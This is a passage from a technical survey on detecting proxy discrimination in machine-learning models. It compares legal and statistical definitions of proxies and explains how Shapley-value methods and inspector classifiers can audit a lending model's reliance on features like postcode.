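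They motivate this with four banks. One uses race openly. Another approves applicants from white postcodes, using postcode in place of race. A third approves applicants from one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black one, so its criterion is unrelated to race. The last bank favours white postcodes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline, which removes the association between race and offers. The last two banks cannot be told apart from outcome statistics, but they can be from their code, because only the last bank's code contains a test that separates white from Black postcodes.

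If a fair lender would have ignored postcodes, the third bank discriminates under the definition of induced discrimination, because it gives postcodes an influence they should not have and each postcode on its own is associated with race. Datta and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the bank's criterion, taken as a whole, is not associated with race.

They also require prediction in both directions: the intermediate result must predict Z, and Z must predict the result. Otherwise almost every model would fail, since its inputs taken together usually predict any protected attribute. Tschantz illustrates the requirement with a gym. A member's locker number reveals the member's sex, but sex does not reveal the locker number, so only the locker room counts as a proxy. To allow for imperfect proxies, Datta and colleagues measure the association by

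d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z | X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once X is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The association measure is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for an unrelated variable. Influence is the chance that the output changes when a randomly chosen person's intermediate result replaces the applicant's own. An auditor sets one minimum for association and another for influence.

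The value of d can be much lower than the correlation. If two groups of equal size live in two neighbourhoods, with 80% of each group in the neighbourhood associated with it, the correlation between neighbourhood and group is 0.6, as in the loan example, but d is only 0.16. An auditor who set the minimum d at 0.2 would miss the postcode, although it induces discrimination at any correlation. The definition can also be too broad. Tschantz points out that a gym could use a member's locker room to predict which exit they will want to be picked up from. This is proxy use, although nobody would think the model had given the locker room undue influence. Datta and colleagues leave such cases to human judgement, and count proxy use as proxy discrimination only if people decide that it is inappropriate.

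They tie the definition to the code because they proved that input-output behaviour is not enough. They wanted a definition that meets four conditions:

- a model that uses Z itself has proxy use;
- replacing an input with a calculation that predicts it perfectly does not remove proxy use;
- adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference;
- a model whose inputs are independent of Z has no proxy use.

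No definition based only on behaviour can meet all four, because a proxy's effects can cancel out. But a definition that relies on code can classify programs with identical outputs differently. Let q be an indicator of race that a program infers from postcodes. A program that computes x1 + q − q has proxy use, because changing only one occurrence of q would change the result, while a program that computes x1 does not. The definition of induced discrimination treats the two programs alike, and an auditor can apply it without seeing the code.

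### When proxying is direct discrimination in European law

Weerts and colleagues based a legal test on capacity and use. The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters because a company can defend indirect discrimination by showing a proportionate justification, a defence that is generally unavailable for direct discrimination. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union barred insurers from using sex to set premiums, even though it helps to predict claims.

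Disparate treatment under American law requires intent or an explicit classification, so most scholars assume that a blind model avoids it unless someone chose the features to do harm. European law requires neither, only that someone received worse treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic. Courts have held that some criteria are inseparable from such a characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), for instance, the EU court treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination. Weerts and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to a model if it contains a criterion with an "inextricable link" to the characteristic (proxy capacity) and that criterion significantly influences a worse outcome for the claimant (proxy use).

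British judges interpret the link as an exact correspondence, in which everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Some men got in free, but everyone who lost out because of the different ages was a man. The EU court has been more flexible, holding that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs can be direct discrimination even though it also affects people whose signs are not religious. Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that courts want a deterministic link, meaning that the criterion would not have applied to this person but for the characteristic, though no court has stated the rule in those terms.

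The postcode in the loan example would fail this test, because White applicants in poor neighbourhoods are penalised too. Anyone challenging its use would probably have to claim indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify. The legal test therefore excludes many cases of induced discrimination. Weerts and colleagues intend it to identify the clearest cases and warn against using it to certify that a model is free of discrimination.

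They also showed why an average measure of association can hide an inextricable link. In the Adult census data, the feature "relationship" had a mutual information with sex of only 0.271, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means the two are interchangeable. But 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" were men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 listed as "wife" were women. Many other categories, such as "unmarried", were much weaker indicators of sex and lowered the average.

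### Sharma's test of capacity

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) responded to this problem by looking for a feature's most revealing values. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as tenths of the population or individual categories. The feature counts as a proxy if, in any region, the share of people who belong to the protected group is at least

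T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the required strength of evidence. The formula comes from Bayes' rule: the odds that a person belongs to the group must be at least B times higher in the region than in the population. With B = 19 and a group that makes up half the population, the odds rise from 1 to 19, so T is 0.95. For a group that makes up 3%, the odds rise from 0.031 to 0.588, and T is 0.37. A fixed cut-off of 0.95 would demand evidence of strength 614 for the smaller group, so it would seldom find proxies for minorities.

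Sharma compared the test with mutual information on artificial features, each with 10,000 records and a protected group of 20%, which makes T about 0.83. Membership rose gradually with one feature, jumped within a single tenth of another, and depended on a value of the third that only 1% of people had. All three had evidence of strength 40 built in. The highest group share that the test found was 0.89, 0.86 and 0.85 respectively, so it would flag all three. Mutual information was 0.263 for the gradual feature, 0.126 for the jump and 0.012 for the rare value. It was 0.014 for a gradual feature with evidence of strength 2, so a cut-off low enough to catch the rare value would also catch this much weaker feature, which has a twentieth of the strength.

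The comparison favours Sharma's test because the artificial features got their strength from the group's share in one region, which the test measures. Mutual information is low for the rare value because 99% of people do not have it. A lender might reasonably care less about such a value if it is worried about the total effect on a group, but should care a lot if it is worried about a direct-discrimination claim from one person.

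On the Adult data with B = 19, the test picked out "husband", "wife" and several countries of birth. The Philippines was one, since 95% of the people born there were Asian or Pacific Islander. The Dominican Republic was another, although only 20% of the people born there belonged to the small group recorded as "other" race. Weerts and colleagues doubt that courts would accept country of birth as inextricably linked to race, because the EU court has ruled that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

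Sharma leaves the choice of B open but suggests that organisations calibrate it with features they already consider acceptable, such as credit scores, which differ between groups. A lender that follows this advice will set B so that the features it has already approved pass. A definition that Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve deals with credit scores more directly. Under it, a feature is a proxy only if it has no remaining association with the outcome once Z is known. Sharma rejects this definition because whether a feature is a proxy would then depend on what the model predicts.

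But a test of capacity alone cannot show what a model does with a feature. In the example with two neighbourhoods, the largest group share is 0.8, below the 0.95 at which a feature fails, so the postcode passes even if the model uses it only as a stand-in for race. The test also considers only one feature at a time, so each of the ten weak features passes, though their best combination has a correlation of 0.71 with Z. Sharma also offers a method for correcting the features that fail.

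The table shows how the definitions apply to three cases, assuming that the credit score has the same influence as in a fair process and that a fair process would also ignore the revealing feature.

| Account | Postcode used only as a stand-in for race | Credit score correlated with race and predictive within each group | Revealing feature that the model ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced discrimination | Yes | No | No |
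| Substitution (Tschantz) | Yes | Only if leaving out race increases its weight | No |
| Proxy discrimination (Kilbertus and colleagues) | Yes, if race influences postcode and someone labels it a proxy | Only if someone labels it a proxy | No, unless it affects a feature in use |
| Forbidden paths (*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*) | Yes, if the effect exceeds the threshold | No, if the score is a justified criterion | No, unless it affects a feature in use |
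| Proxy use (Datta and colleagues) | Only if postcode and race predict each other well | Only if score and race predict each other well | No |
| Direct discrimination (Weerts and colleagues) | Only if the link is inextricable | No | No |
| Capacity (Sharma) | Only if some postcode's group share reaches T | Only if some range of scores reaches T | Yes, if some value's group share reaches T |

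## Measuring a feature's influence with Shapley values

To find induced discrimination, an auditor has to check whether a model relies on the postcode more than a fair process would. Controlled direct effects are hard to use for this because a feature has a separate effect for every pair of its values and every setting of the other inputs. Grabowicz and colleagues summarise a feature's influence with one of two averages, the Shapley value and the marginal direct effect.

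### From cooperative games to predictions

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way for a team to divide its earnings. A cooperative game has a set of players and a function v, where v(S) is what a coalition S of those players would earn by itself. Suppose player A alone earns 40, player B alone earns 20, and the two together earn 100. A adds 40 when joining first and 80 when joining second, so A's Shapley value is the average, 60. B's is the average of 20 and 60, which is 40.

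Shapley values explain a model's prediction for one person by treating the features as players in a game. The value of a coalition of features is the average prediction when those features keep the person's values and the rest are drawn from other people's records. The value is the average prediction for everybody when the coalition is empty, and the person's own prediction when it contains every feature.

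Let w be an applicant's full list of features, protected and permitted, let F be the set of all features, and let T be a set of features that leaves out feature i. The formula that Grabowicz and colleagues use is

SHAP(w_i | w) = Σ_{T ⊆ F∖{i}} [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / (|F| · C(|F| − 1, |T|))

where |F| is the number of features and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The numerator is what feature i adds once the features in T are known. Dividing by the denominator weights it by the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when nothing else is known, 1/6 for each of the other features on its own, and 1/3 when both are known. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is also the name of the most common software for the calculation.

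With only two features, x and z, the formula becomes

SHAP(x | x, z) = ½ E[(Y_{x,Z′} − Y_{X′,Z′}) + (Y_{x,z} − Y_{X′,z})]

where X′ and Z′ belong to a randomly drawn person. The first difference is the effect of revealing x before z, and the second is the effect of revealing it afterwards.

The order in which features are revealed matters when they interact. The clerk in the earlier example charges White applicants β0 − x1 but counts only half of everyone else's salary. Suppose half the applicants are White and salary is independent of race. A non-White applicant with a salary score of 2 pays β0 − 1. Revealing the salary first lowers the expected rate by 1.5, the average of 2 and 1, while revealing it after race lowers the rate by 1. The salary's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −1.25. Race adds nothing if it comes first, because salary scores average zero in both groups,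 and adds 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to −1, the difference between this applicant's rate and the average rate, β0.

According to Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.
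- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal values.

These properties apply to the game, so they guarantee something about the model only if v describes it suitably. An exact calculation needs the value of every coalition. Thirty features form more than a billion coalitions, so software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

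### The values in the loan example

For a linear model the order makes no difference. Take f(x) = β0 + Σ β_i·x_i. Revealing feature i replaces its average with its actual value, which changes the prediction by the same amount whatever else is known. The Shapley value is therefore

SHAP(x_i) = β_i(x_i − E[x_i])

In the loan example every feature has mean zero, so each value is just the coefficient times the feature. With a correlation of 0.6 between postcode and race, the three models give:

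| Model | Salary | Postcode | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: β0 − x1 | −x1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full: β0 − x1 − z | −x1 | 0 | −z |
| Blind: β0 − x1 − 0.6·x2 | −x1 | −0.6·x2 | 0 |

In the blind model, a White applicant with a salary score of 0.5 and a postcode score of −1 pays 0.1 more than average, because the salary lowers the rate by 0.5 and the postcode raises it by 0.6. The fair clerk would have charged this applicant 0.5 less than average.

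To describe a whole model, Grabowicz and colleagues average the absolute Shapley values of a feature over people. If x2 has a standard normal distribution, its average distance from zero is about 0.80, so the postcode's average absolute Shapley value is 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48. That average is zero in both the clean and the full model, and the rise from 0 to 0.48 signals induced discrimination. If salary is also standard normal, its average stays at 0.80 in all three models.

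Race's own Shapley value would mislead an auditor here, because it falls to zero in the blind model. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, proposed testing for demographic parity by checking whether the protected attribute has a negligible SHAP value. They applied the test to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They had no access to the tool, so they trained an imitation with race among its inputs. Race had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled it at random. The test can detect direct use of race, but the blind loan model would pass it even though its average rates for the two groups differ by 0.72. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, proved that the test is exact for a linear model whose features are all independent, but in that case no feature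 can be a proxy for another.

Averaging absolute values loses the direction of an influence. If a model charged better-paid applicants more, with a salary coefficient of +1, salary's average would still be 0.80, the same as under the fair clerk. An auditor should therefore also compare the two models' values for each applicant.

### The marginal direct effect

For the protected attribute, the marginal direct effect (MDE) averages the controlled direct effect over everybody's permitted features:

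MDE_Y(z′, z) = Σ_x (E[Y | x, z′] − E[Y | x, z]) · P(x)

For a permitted feature, the average is over the other permitted features and Z. In the loan models, this average equals the controlled direct effect because a change in postcode has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. To summarise a feature's influence, Grabowicz and colleagues average the absolute effect of moving between two randomly drawn values over many such pairs. For a standard normal postcode, this gives 0.68 in the blind model, compared with a SHAP average of 0.48. The two measures are not directly comparable, because two random people differ from each other more, on average, than one person differs from the mean.

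Causal research more often uses the natural direct effect, which changes Z from z to z′ but leaves X as it would have been under z. If Z influences X, the weights in the formula become P(x | z). If X influences Z, or the two share a cause, the weights remain P(x). The same data can therefore give different results depending on whether Z influences X.

In the Berkeley admissions figures, the measured effect of sex depends on which sex is the starting point and on whether sex influences which department people apply to. Each measure is a weighted average of the departments' gaps, where a gap is the women's admission rate minus the men's. If sex influences the choice of department, the natural direct effect of changing men to women weights the gaps by the men's applications and is about 7 percentage points in women's favour. The effect of changing women to men weights them by the women's applications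 and is almost exactly zero. If sex does not influence the choice of department, the weights are everyone's applications and the average gap is 4 points, which is also the marginal direct effect.

Grabowicz and colleagues argue that a measure of direct discrimination should not depend on the arrow's direction, and that choosing one group as the reference is arbitrary. The choice is not always arbitrary, since someone may want to know how the men would have fared if the departments had treated them as women. But an auditor can calculate the marginal direct effect without knowing the arrow's direction.

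The marginal direct effect can also miss discrimination, because effects in opposite directions cancel. The clerk who halves non-White applicants' salary scores overcharges those with above-average pay and undercharges those with below-average pay. Salary scores average zero, so the marginal direct effect of race is zero. The average absolute SHAP value of race is 0.10, because taking absolute values before averaging prevents the effects from cancelling.

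### Breaking correlations or keeping them

The value of a coalition depends on how the unknown features are filled in. Suppose the salary is known and the postcode is not. Interventional SHAP draws the postcode from all applicants, while conditional SHAP draws it only from applicants with that salary. In symbols, where x_S stands for the known features and X_R for the rest,

- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]
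- conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional and conditional Shapley values agree when the features are independent. The 2022 formula is interventional, and so is the default in the SHAP software, partly because conditional averages are hard to estimate (Ferrara 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*).

They give different answers about proxies. Take the blind loan model and add race as a fourth player next to salary, postcode and the base rate's constant, which never changes and can be ignored. The model does not read race, so changing it never changes the prediction, and interventional SHAP gives it exactly zero. Under conditional SHAP, learning an applicant's race first changes the expected postcode score to 0.6·z and so changes the expected rate by −0.6 × 0.6·z = −0.36·z. Learning race after the postcode changes nothing. Race comes before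 the postcode in half the orders, so its value is

½ × (−0.36·z) = −0.18·z

The postcode gets the remainder, −0.6·x2 + 0.18·z.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP still gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest that this could expose a model's reliance on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, but note that a simple correlation analysis could do the same.

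Even conditional SHAP can miss such reliance. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, x1 is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected attribute is z = x1², and the model's output is a positive multiple of x1. The average output is the same in both groups, so z gets a Shapley value of zero under both variants. But if the model approves only people with x1 above 1.5, it approves half the group with z = 4 and nobody in the group with z = 1.

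### True to the model or true to the data

The case for interventional SHAP is that an explanation of a model's output should reflect what causes that output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that outputs x1, in a population where a second feature x2 always equals x1 and both are 0 or 1. Conditional SHAP gives x2 a value of +1/4 or −1/4, although the model ignores it. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Changing where someone lives may change their salary, but anyone can enter a different postcode and leave the salary alone, and only the entered numbers cause the output. Intervening on some of these numbers leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and averaging the output over that distribution gives the interventional average.

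When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional averages and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the definition itself should use interventional averages. In their experiments on linear models, interventional values had smaller errors. But they measured error against β_i(x_i − E[x_i]), which is the interventional value itself, so the experiments cannot show which variant is better. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation and should not be used on correlated features.

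Frye and colleagues object that interventional SHAP evaluates the model on people who could not exist, such as a husband who has never married. The model's output for such a person may be meaningless, because no training record resembled that person. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object that interventional SHAP counts only direct effects. In their model of bicycle rentals, the method gave nearly the same explanation for an October day and a December day that were both about 13°C, although that is cold for October and warm for December. Someone who thinks race shapes where people live might similarly want an explanation of a loan model to include race.

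Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". They tested this in two settings:

- Loans: they trained a model of default risk on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They let each applicant replace up to ten features with the average, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. Interventional rankings reduced the predicted risk much faster.
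- Genes: they simulated patients' response to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional rankings found more of the 40 genes. However, interventional SHAP did about as well when they trained a model that spreads weight over correlated genes, which took seconds instead of six hours.

The loan result follows almost directly from the linear formula, because replacing a feature with its average removes β_i(x_i − E[x_i]) from the model's score. Still, it shows that interventional values describe what the model would do with different inputs, as do the controlled direct effects used to define induced discrimination.

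### Causal and asymmetric versions

Two other versions use causal knowledge. Causal Shapley values, from Heskes and colleagues, set the known features by intervention and let the features they influence change accordingly. In the blind loan model, race gets −0.18·z if it influences where people live, but zero if race and postcode only share a cause. Asymmetric Shapley values, from Frye and colleagues, average over only some of the feature orders. If causes always come before their effects and race influences postcode, race gets the full −0.36·z. This is the difference between a group's average rate and the overall average, so the two groups differ by 0.72, which is the demographic disparity in average rates.

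Now compare the fair clerk, who charges β0 − x1, in a population where the average salary score is 0.4 for White applicants and −0.4 for others. The table shows the value each method gives race, which neither the model nor the clerk uses:

| Method | Blind model that penalises postcodes | Fair clerk, with salary associated with race |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | −0.18·z | −0.20·z |
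| Causal, if race influences the feature | −0.18·z | −0.20·z |
| Causal, if race and the feature share a cause | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, race always first | −0.36·z | −0.40·z |
| Asymmetric, race always last | 0 | 0 |

An auditor can't tell the redlining model from the fair clerk by any of these values for race. Where race gets any credit, the fair clerk looks slightly worse. The credit that conditional SHAP assigns to race measures how strongly the output is associated with race, whatever the reason for the association.

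Frye and colleagues' method can separate the cases if someone names the resolving variables, those through which race may acceptably act. The analyst then uses only orders that place those variables before race. If salary is resolving and postcode is not, three orders remain, and race comes before postcode in one of them. Race then gets −0.12·z in the blind model and zero under the fair clerk. Frye and colleagues tested the method on two simulated sets of college admissions in which men and women applied to different departments. In the first, department choice explained the whole gap between the sexes. In the second, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. With department as the resolving variable, gender got a value of zero in the first set and a clearly non-zero value in the second.

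The method has the same weakness as other accounts based on permitted paths. It passes the lender who charges β0 − 3·x1, because salary comes before race and explains the whole rate. Comparing interventional values with those of the clean process would catch this lender, since salary's average absolute value rises from 0.80 in the clean process to 2.39 in the lender's.

Asymmetric values can also change abruptly with the assumed order. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst assumes that the first feature causes the second, even if the effect has zero strength, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1/2. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) find further cases of counter-intuitive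 credit and argue that it can point to the wrong root cause.

### What a comparison between models requires

Detecting induced discrimination requires a reference model for comparison. This is either the clean process or, if the bias is a simple surcharge, a full model.

Under conditional SHAP, however, a full model is a poor reference even for a simple surcharge. The full loan model ignores the postcode, but the postcode still gets credit because learning it before race helps to predict race, which the model uses. If the estimate of race from postcode is 0.6·x2, the postcode gets −0.3·x2, which has an average magnitude of 0.24. An auditor who then calculates the blind model's values from its own two inputs would see a rise from 0.24 to 0.48, half the true rise from 0 to 0.48.

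To train a full model, the auditor also needs data on Z for every training record. Even when the clean process is known, the auditor needs some data on Z to check which features are associated with it, because a change in the influence of a feature not associated with Z does not count as induced discrimination.

Both models' values must also use the same output scale and the same background distribution, the people from whom the unknown features are drawn. Suppose the auditor evaluates the fair clerk's formula on applicants whose average salary score is 0, using those applicants as the background. The auditor then evaluates an identical formula on the same applicants, but uses existing customers, whose average score is 0.5, as the background. Each salary value changes from −x1 to −(x1 − 0.5), and the average absolute value rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Salary would appear to gain 12% in influence,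 although its coefficient is −1 in both cases.

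## Testing whether explanation values differ between groups

An auditor who has no reference model can still use several tests that check whether the audited model's Shapley values differ between groups, such as men and women. These tests need the protected attribute Z for the people in the test data, but they don't need a clean process.

### The protected attribute's own value

The simplest check is whether Z has a Shapley value of zero. This is an exact test of demographic parity for a linear model whose inputs, including Z, are all independent of one another. Mougan and colleagues proved that in such a model a zero value for Z also means that the full set of Shapley values is independent of Z.

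The proof fails when the inputs are related. In the counterexample with z = x1², x1 is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the model is β0 + β1·x1. The model does not use z, so the interventional value of z is zero. The conditional value is ½·β1·E[x1 | z], which is also zero because x1 is equally likely to be positive or negative in each group. But the predictions are β0 ± β1 in one group and β0 ± 2β1 in the other, so they depend on z.

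*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) reports a similar mismatch on real data. The tool, a code editor extension, trains a small neural network on a developer's dataset and checks the network for bias. On the Adult census data, the network's inputs included race, sex, age and native country. Race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for level of education and 0.690 for age. But one racial group received favourable predictions at 0.564 times the rate of the other, well below the four-fifths rule of thumb.

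Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race acted through correlated features. This is plausible, but the same ratio could arise if education predicted income equally well in every group and the groups differed in education. The tool also splits every attribute in two by whether its numerical code is above zero. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari admit that this is a poor fit for attributes with more than two values, and race has five in this dataset. The result therefore shows that a tiny value for race can occur alongside a large disparity, but it doesn't establish what caused the disparity.

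Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled experiment in *Explainability for fair machine learning*. They trained a neural network on Adult with sex as an input, then continued the training with a penalty on any change in output when they switched a person's sex. The Shapley value of sex fell to zero, but the new model made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98% of the test records, and the demographic disparity fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The values for marital status and relationship, which are both associated with sex, rose instead, much as postcode gained influence in the loan example.

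### Equal treatment

Mougan and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition that they call equal treatment:

S(f, X) ⊥ Z

Here S(f, X) is the list of Shapley values for a person's prediction, and ⊥ means statistical independence. If a model satisfies the condition, how much each feature contributed to a person's prediction gives no information about that person's group.

Equal treatment implies demographic parity. A prediction equals the average prediction plus the sum of the person's Shapley values. If the whole list of values is independent of Z, then so is their sum, and therefore so is the prediction.

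The converse fails because group differences in the Shapley values of individual features can cancel out in the prediction. For example, suppose the model f = x1 + x2 is applied to two groups of equal size. Within each group, x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Their means are 1 and 0 in group A, and 0 and 1 in group B. Predictions have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 in both groups, so demographic parity holds and the prediction contains no information about group membership. The Shapley values are x1 − 0.5 and x2 − 0.5, which average +0.5 and −0.5 in group A and the reverse in group B. The first Shapley value minus the second is higher for a random member of A than for a random member of B 84% of the time.

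The condition applies to the values jointly, so checking them one at a time is not enough. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent coin flips scored 0 or 1, the model is f = x1 − x2, and z is 1 if the flips match and 0 if they don't. Each Shapley value on its own is independent of z, but the prediction depends on z because it is 0 exactly when the flips match. Mougan and colleagues use this example against a 2020 proposal by Scott Lundberg, which compares the groups' average values feature by feature.

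Features that the model ignores can depend on Z without violating equal treatment, because their interventional values are zero for everyone. In a linear model, equal treatment holds if the features the model uses are jointly independent of Z.

### The classifier test

To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second classifier, which they call an inspector, to guess Z from the Shapley values:

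1. Split the data into three parts and train the model on the first. (An existing model can skip this step.)
2. Calculate Shapley values for the people in the second part, and train the inspector to predict Z from them, leaving out any value for Z itself.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on the third part. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.
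4. If the AUC is reliably above 0.5, find out which Shapley values the inspector relies on.

If the Shapley values are independent of Z, every inspector has an AUC of 0.5, apart from sampling error. Mougan and colleagues use a Brunner–Munzel test, a standard comparison of two sets of scores, to decide whether the AUC is further above 0.5 than chance would explain. They prefer AUC to accuracy because the groups may differ in size. The test needs no recorded outcomes, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) presents it as a way to monitor a deployed model before anyone knows how its decisions turned out.

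The first experiments used 10,000 simulated records with three features, of which only x3 was related to Z. The inspector's AUC rose steadily with the strength of this relationship when the outcome depended on all three features, but stayed near 0.5 when it depended only on x1 and x2. Two baseline classifiers that received the features flagged a problem in the second case too, because they could predict Z from x3 whether or not the model used it. A third baseline received only the model's predictions, so it tested demographic parity. It raised no false alarm, but it was less sensitive when the model did use x3.

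Ferrara compared pairs of racial groups in US census data from California, using boosted decision trees as the main model and a logistic regression as the inspector. On the income task, the inspector's AUC was 0.501 when Ferrara assigned people to groups at random, and between 0.598 and 0.795 for the real pairs. The table compares the inspector with the demographic-parity baseline on four tasks.

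| Predicted outcome | Groups compared | AUC from Shapley values | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| High income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| In employment | Black and Other | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Same address a year earlier | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

In the last three rows, the predictions contain almost no information about race while the Shapley values contain a good deal, as in the example where f = x1 + x2. But some gap between the columns is expected by construction. The prediction is the sum of the Shapley values plus a constant, so the values always contain at least as much information about race as the prediction does.

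An AUC near 0.5 is weaker evidence than a high one, since the inspector may be a poor classifier. For a single model, Ferrara found AUCs from 0.634 with a decision tree to 0.821 with logistic regression. Logistic regression can also fail, as in the coin-flip example, where its AUC would be 0.5 because neither value is useful alone, although the two together determine z. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of inspector before concluding that a model passes.

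Ferrara found almost no difference between interventional and conditional SHAP. On the income task, the two variants' AUCs for White and Other agreed to five decimal places. The models were linear, and for linear models both variants are normally linear combinations of the same features, so the inspector received the same information either way. The result may not hold for other models.

### Legitimate differences between groups

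The main objection to the test is that groups can have different Shapley values for legitimate reasons. The fair clerk, for example, charges β0 − x1, so the only non-zero Shapley value is −x1. If salary scores average 0.4 for White applicants and −0.4 for everyone else, and are normally distributed within each group, an inspector can reach an AUC of 0.73 by ranking applicants by salary. The fair clerk therefore fails the test about as badly as the income model does for White and Other, where the AUC was 0.735.

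The AUC is a poor measure of how heavily a model relies on a feature. The lender who charges β0 − 3·x1 also has an AUC of 0.73, because tripling everyone's Shapley value does not change how people rank on it. The blind loan model scores 0.86 because of the postcode, and would score the same if the postcode's coefficient were −0.01 instead of −0.6, unless the inspector were regularised enough to ignore such small values. For linear models, then, the test measures the proxy capacity of the features in use, regardless of how heavily the model relies on them.

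A model can also pass the test while technically inducing discrimination. For example, a lender who charges everyone the same rate satisfies equal treatment, but has changed the influence of salary from −1 to 0.

The test can still catch problems that demographic parity misses. In the linear example where a fairness constraint turned the clean model x2 into 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x1, the irrelevant feature x1 cancelled the association with z, so an audit of the predictions would find nothing wrong. If the features are normally distributed within each group, an inspector would have an AUC of 0.92 on the constrained model's explanations and 0.79 on the clean model's, so the clean model would fail too. An auditor might conclude from the higher AUC that the constraint had made matters worse, but would need the clean model for comparison.

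The same ambiguity affects the last step of the test, in which the auditor identifies the responsible features. On the income task, education was one of the main ones, and Ferrara describes it as a highly discriminatory proxy. But education is also an obvious predictor of income within any racial group. The inspector's coefficients can't show whether the model gives education too much weight.

One response is to compare only people who are alike. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) selects 100 pairs of people, one from each group, whose features are as similar as possible. It then uses a permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels many times, to check whether the two sets of explanations differ more than would be expected by chance. A model counts as unfair if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The paper tests this method on one simulated and eight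 real datasets, building two models for each: one from features only weakly correlated with the sensitive attribute, and one in which the attribute itself visibly favoured one group. The p-values were close to 1 for the first model, except on the small German Credit dataset, and close to 0 for the second.

Matching allows some legitimate differences in outcomes between groups. On a Dutch census dataset, the model built from weakly correlated features had a p-value of 1.000 even though its demographic disparity was 0.140, above the limit of 0.10 that Wang, Huang and colleagues set for fair outcomes.

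But if the model is blind to the protected attribute, matching on every feature can hide discrimination through proxies. Two applicants with the same salary and postcode get identical Shapley values from the blind loan model, whatever their race, so the redlining model passes the test if there is enough data to find close matches. The method can detect a proxy so strong that no close matches exist, as in the simulated dataset, where the proxy was nearly a copy of the sensitive attribute. To detect weaker proxies, the auditor would have to know which features a fair process would use and match only on those.

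*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) explains each prediction several times, using a typical member of a different group as the point of comparison each time, and measures how much the explanation changes. All the comparison points share the person's recorded label, so differences in qualification should not affect the result if the labels are unbiased. But if a biased clerk turned down a qualified applicant, that applicant will be recorded as unqualified, and the method will wrongly compare them with others who have that label.

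### Dividing the gap among features

Instead of testing for any difference at all, Begley and colleagues divide the demographic disparity among the features. Their calculation amounts to taking a feature's average Shapley value in one group and subtracting its average in the other:

Φ_i = E[S_i | z = 0] − E[S_i | z = 1]

These contributions add up to the gap between the groups' average predictions, so a developer cannot reduce the total by shifting influence from one feature to another unless the gap also shrinks.

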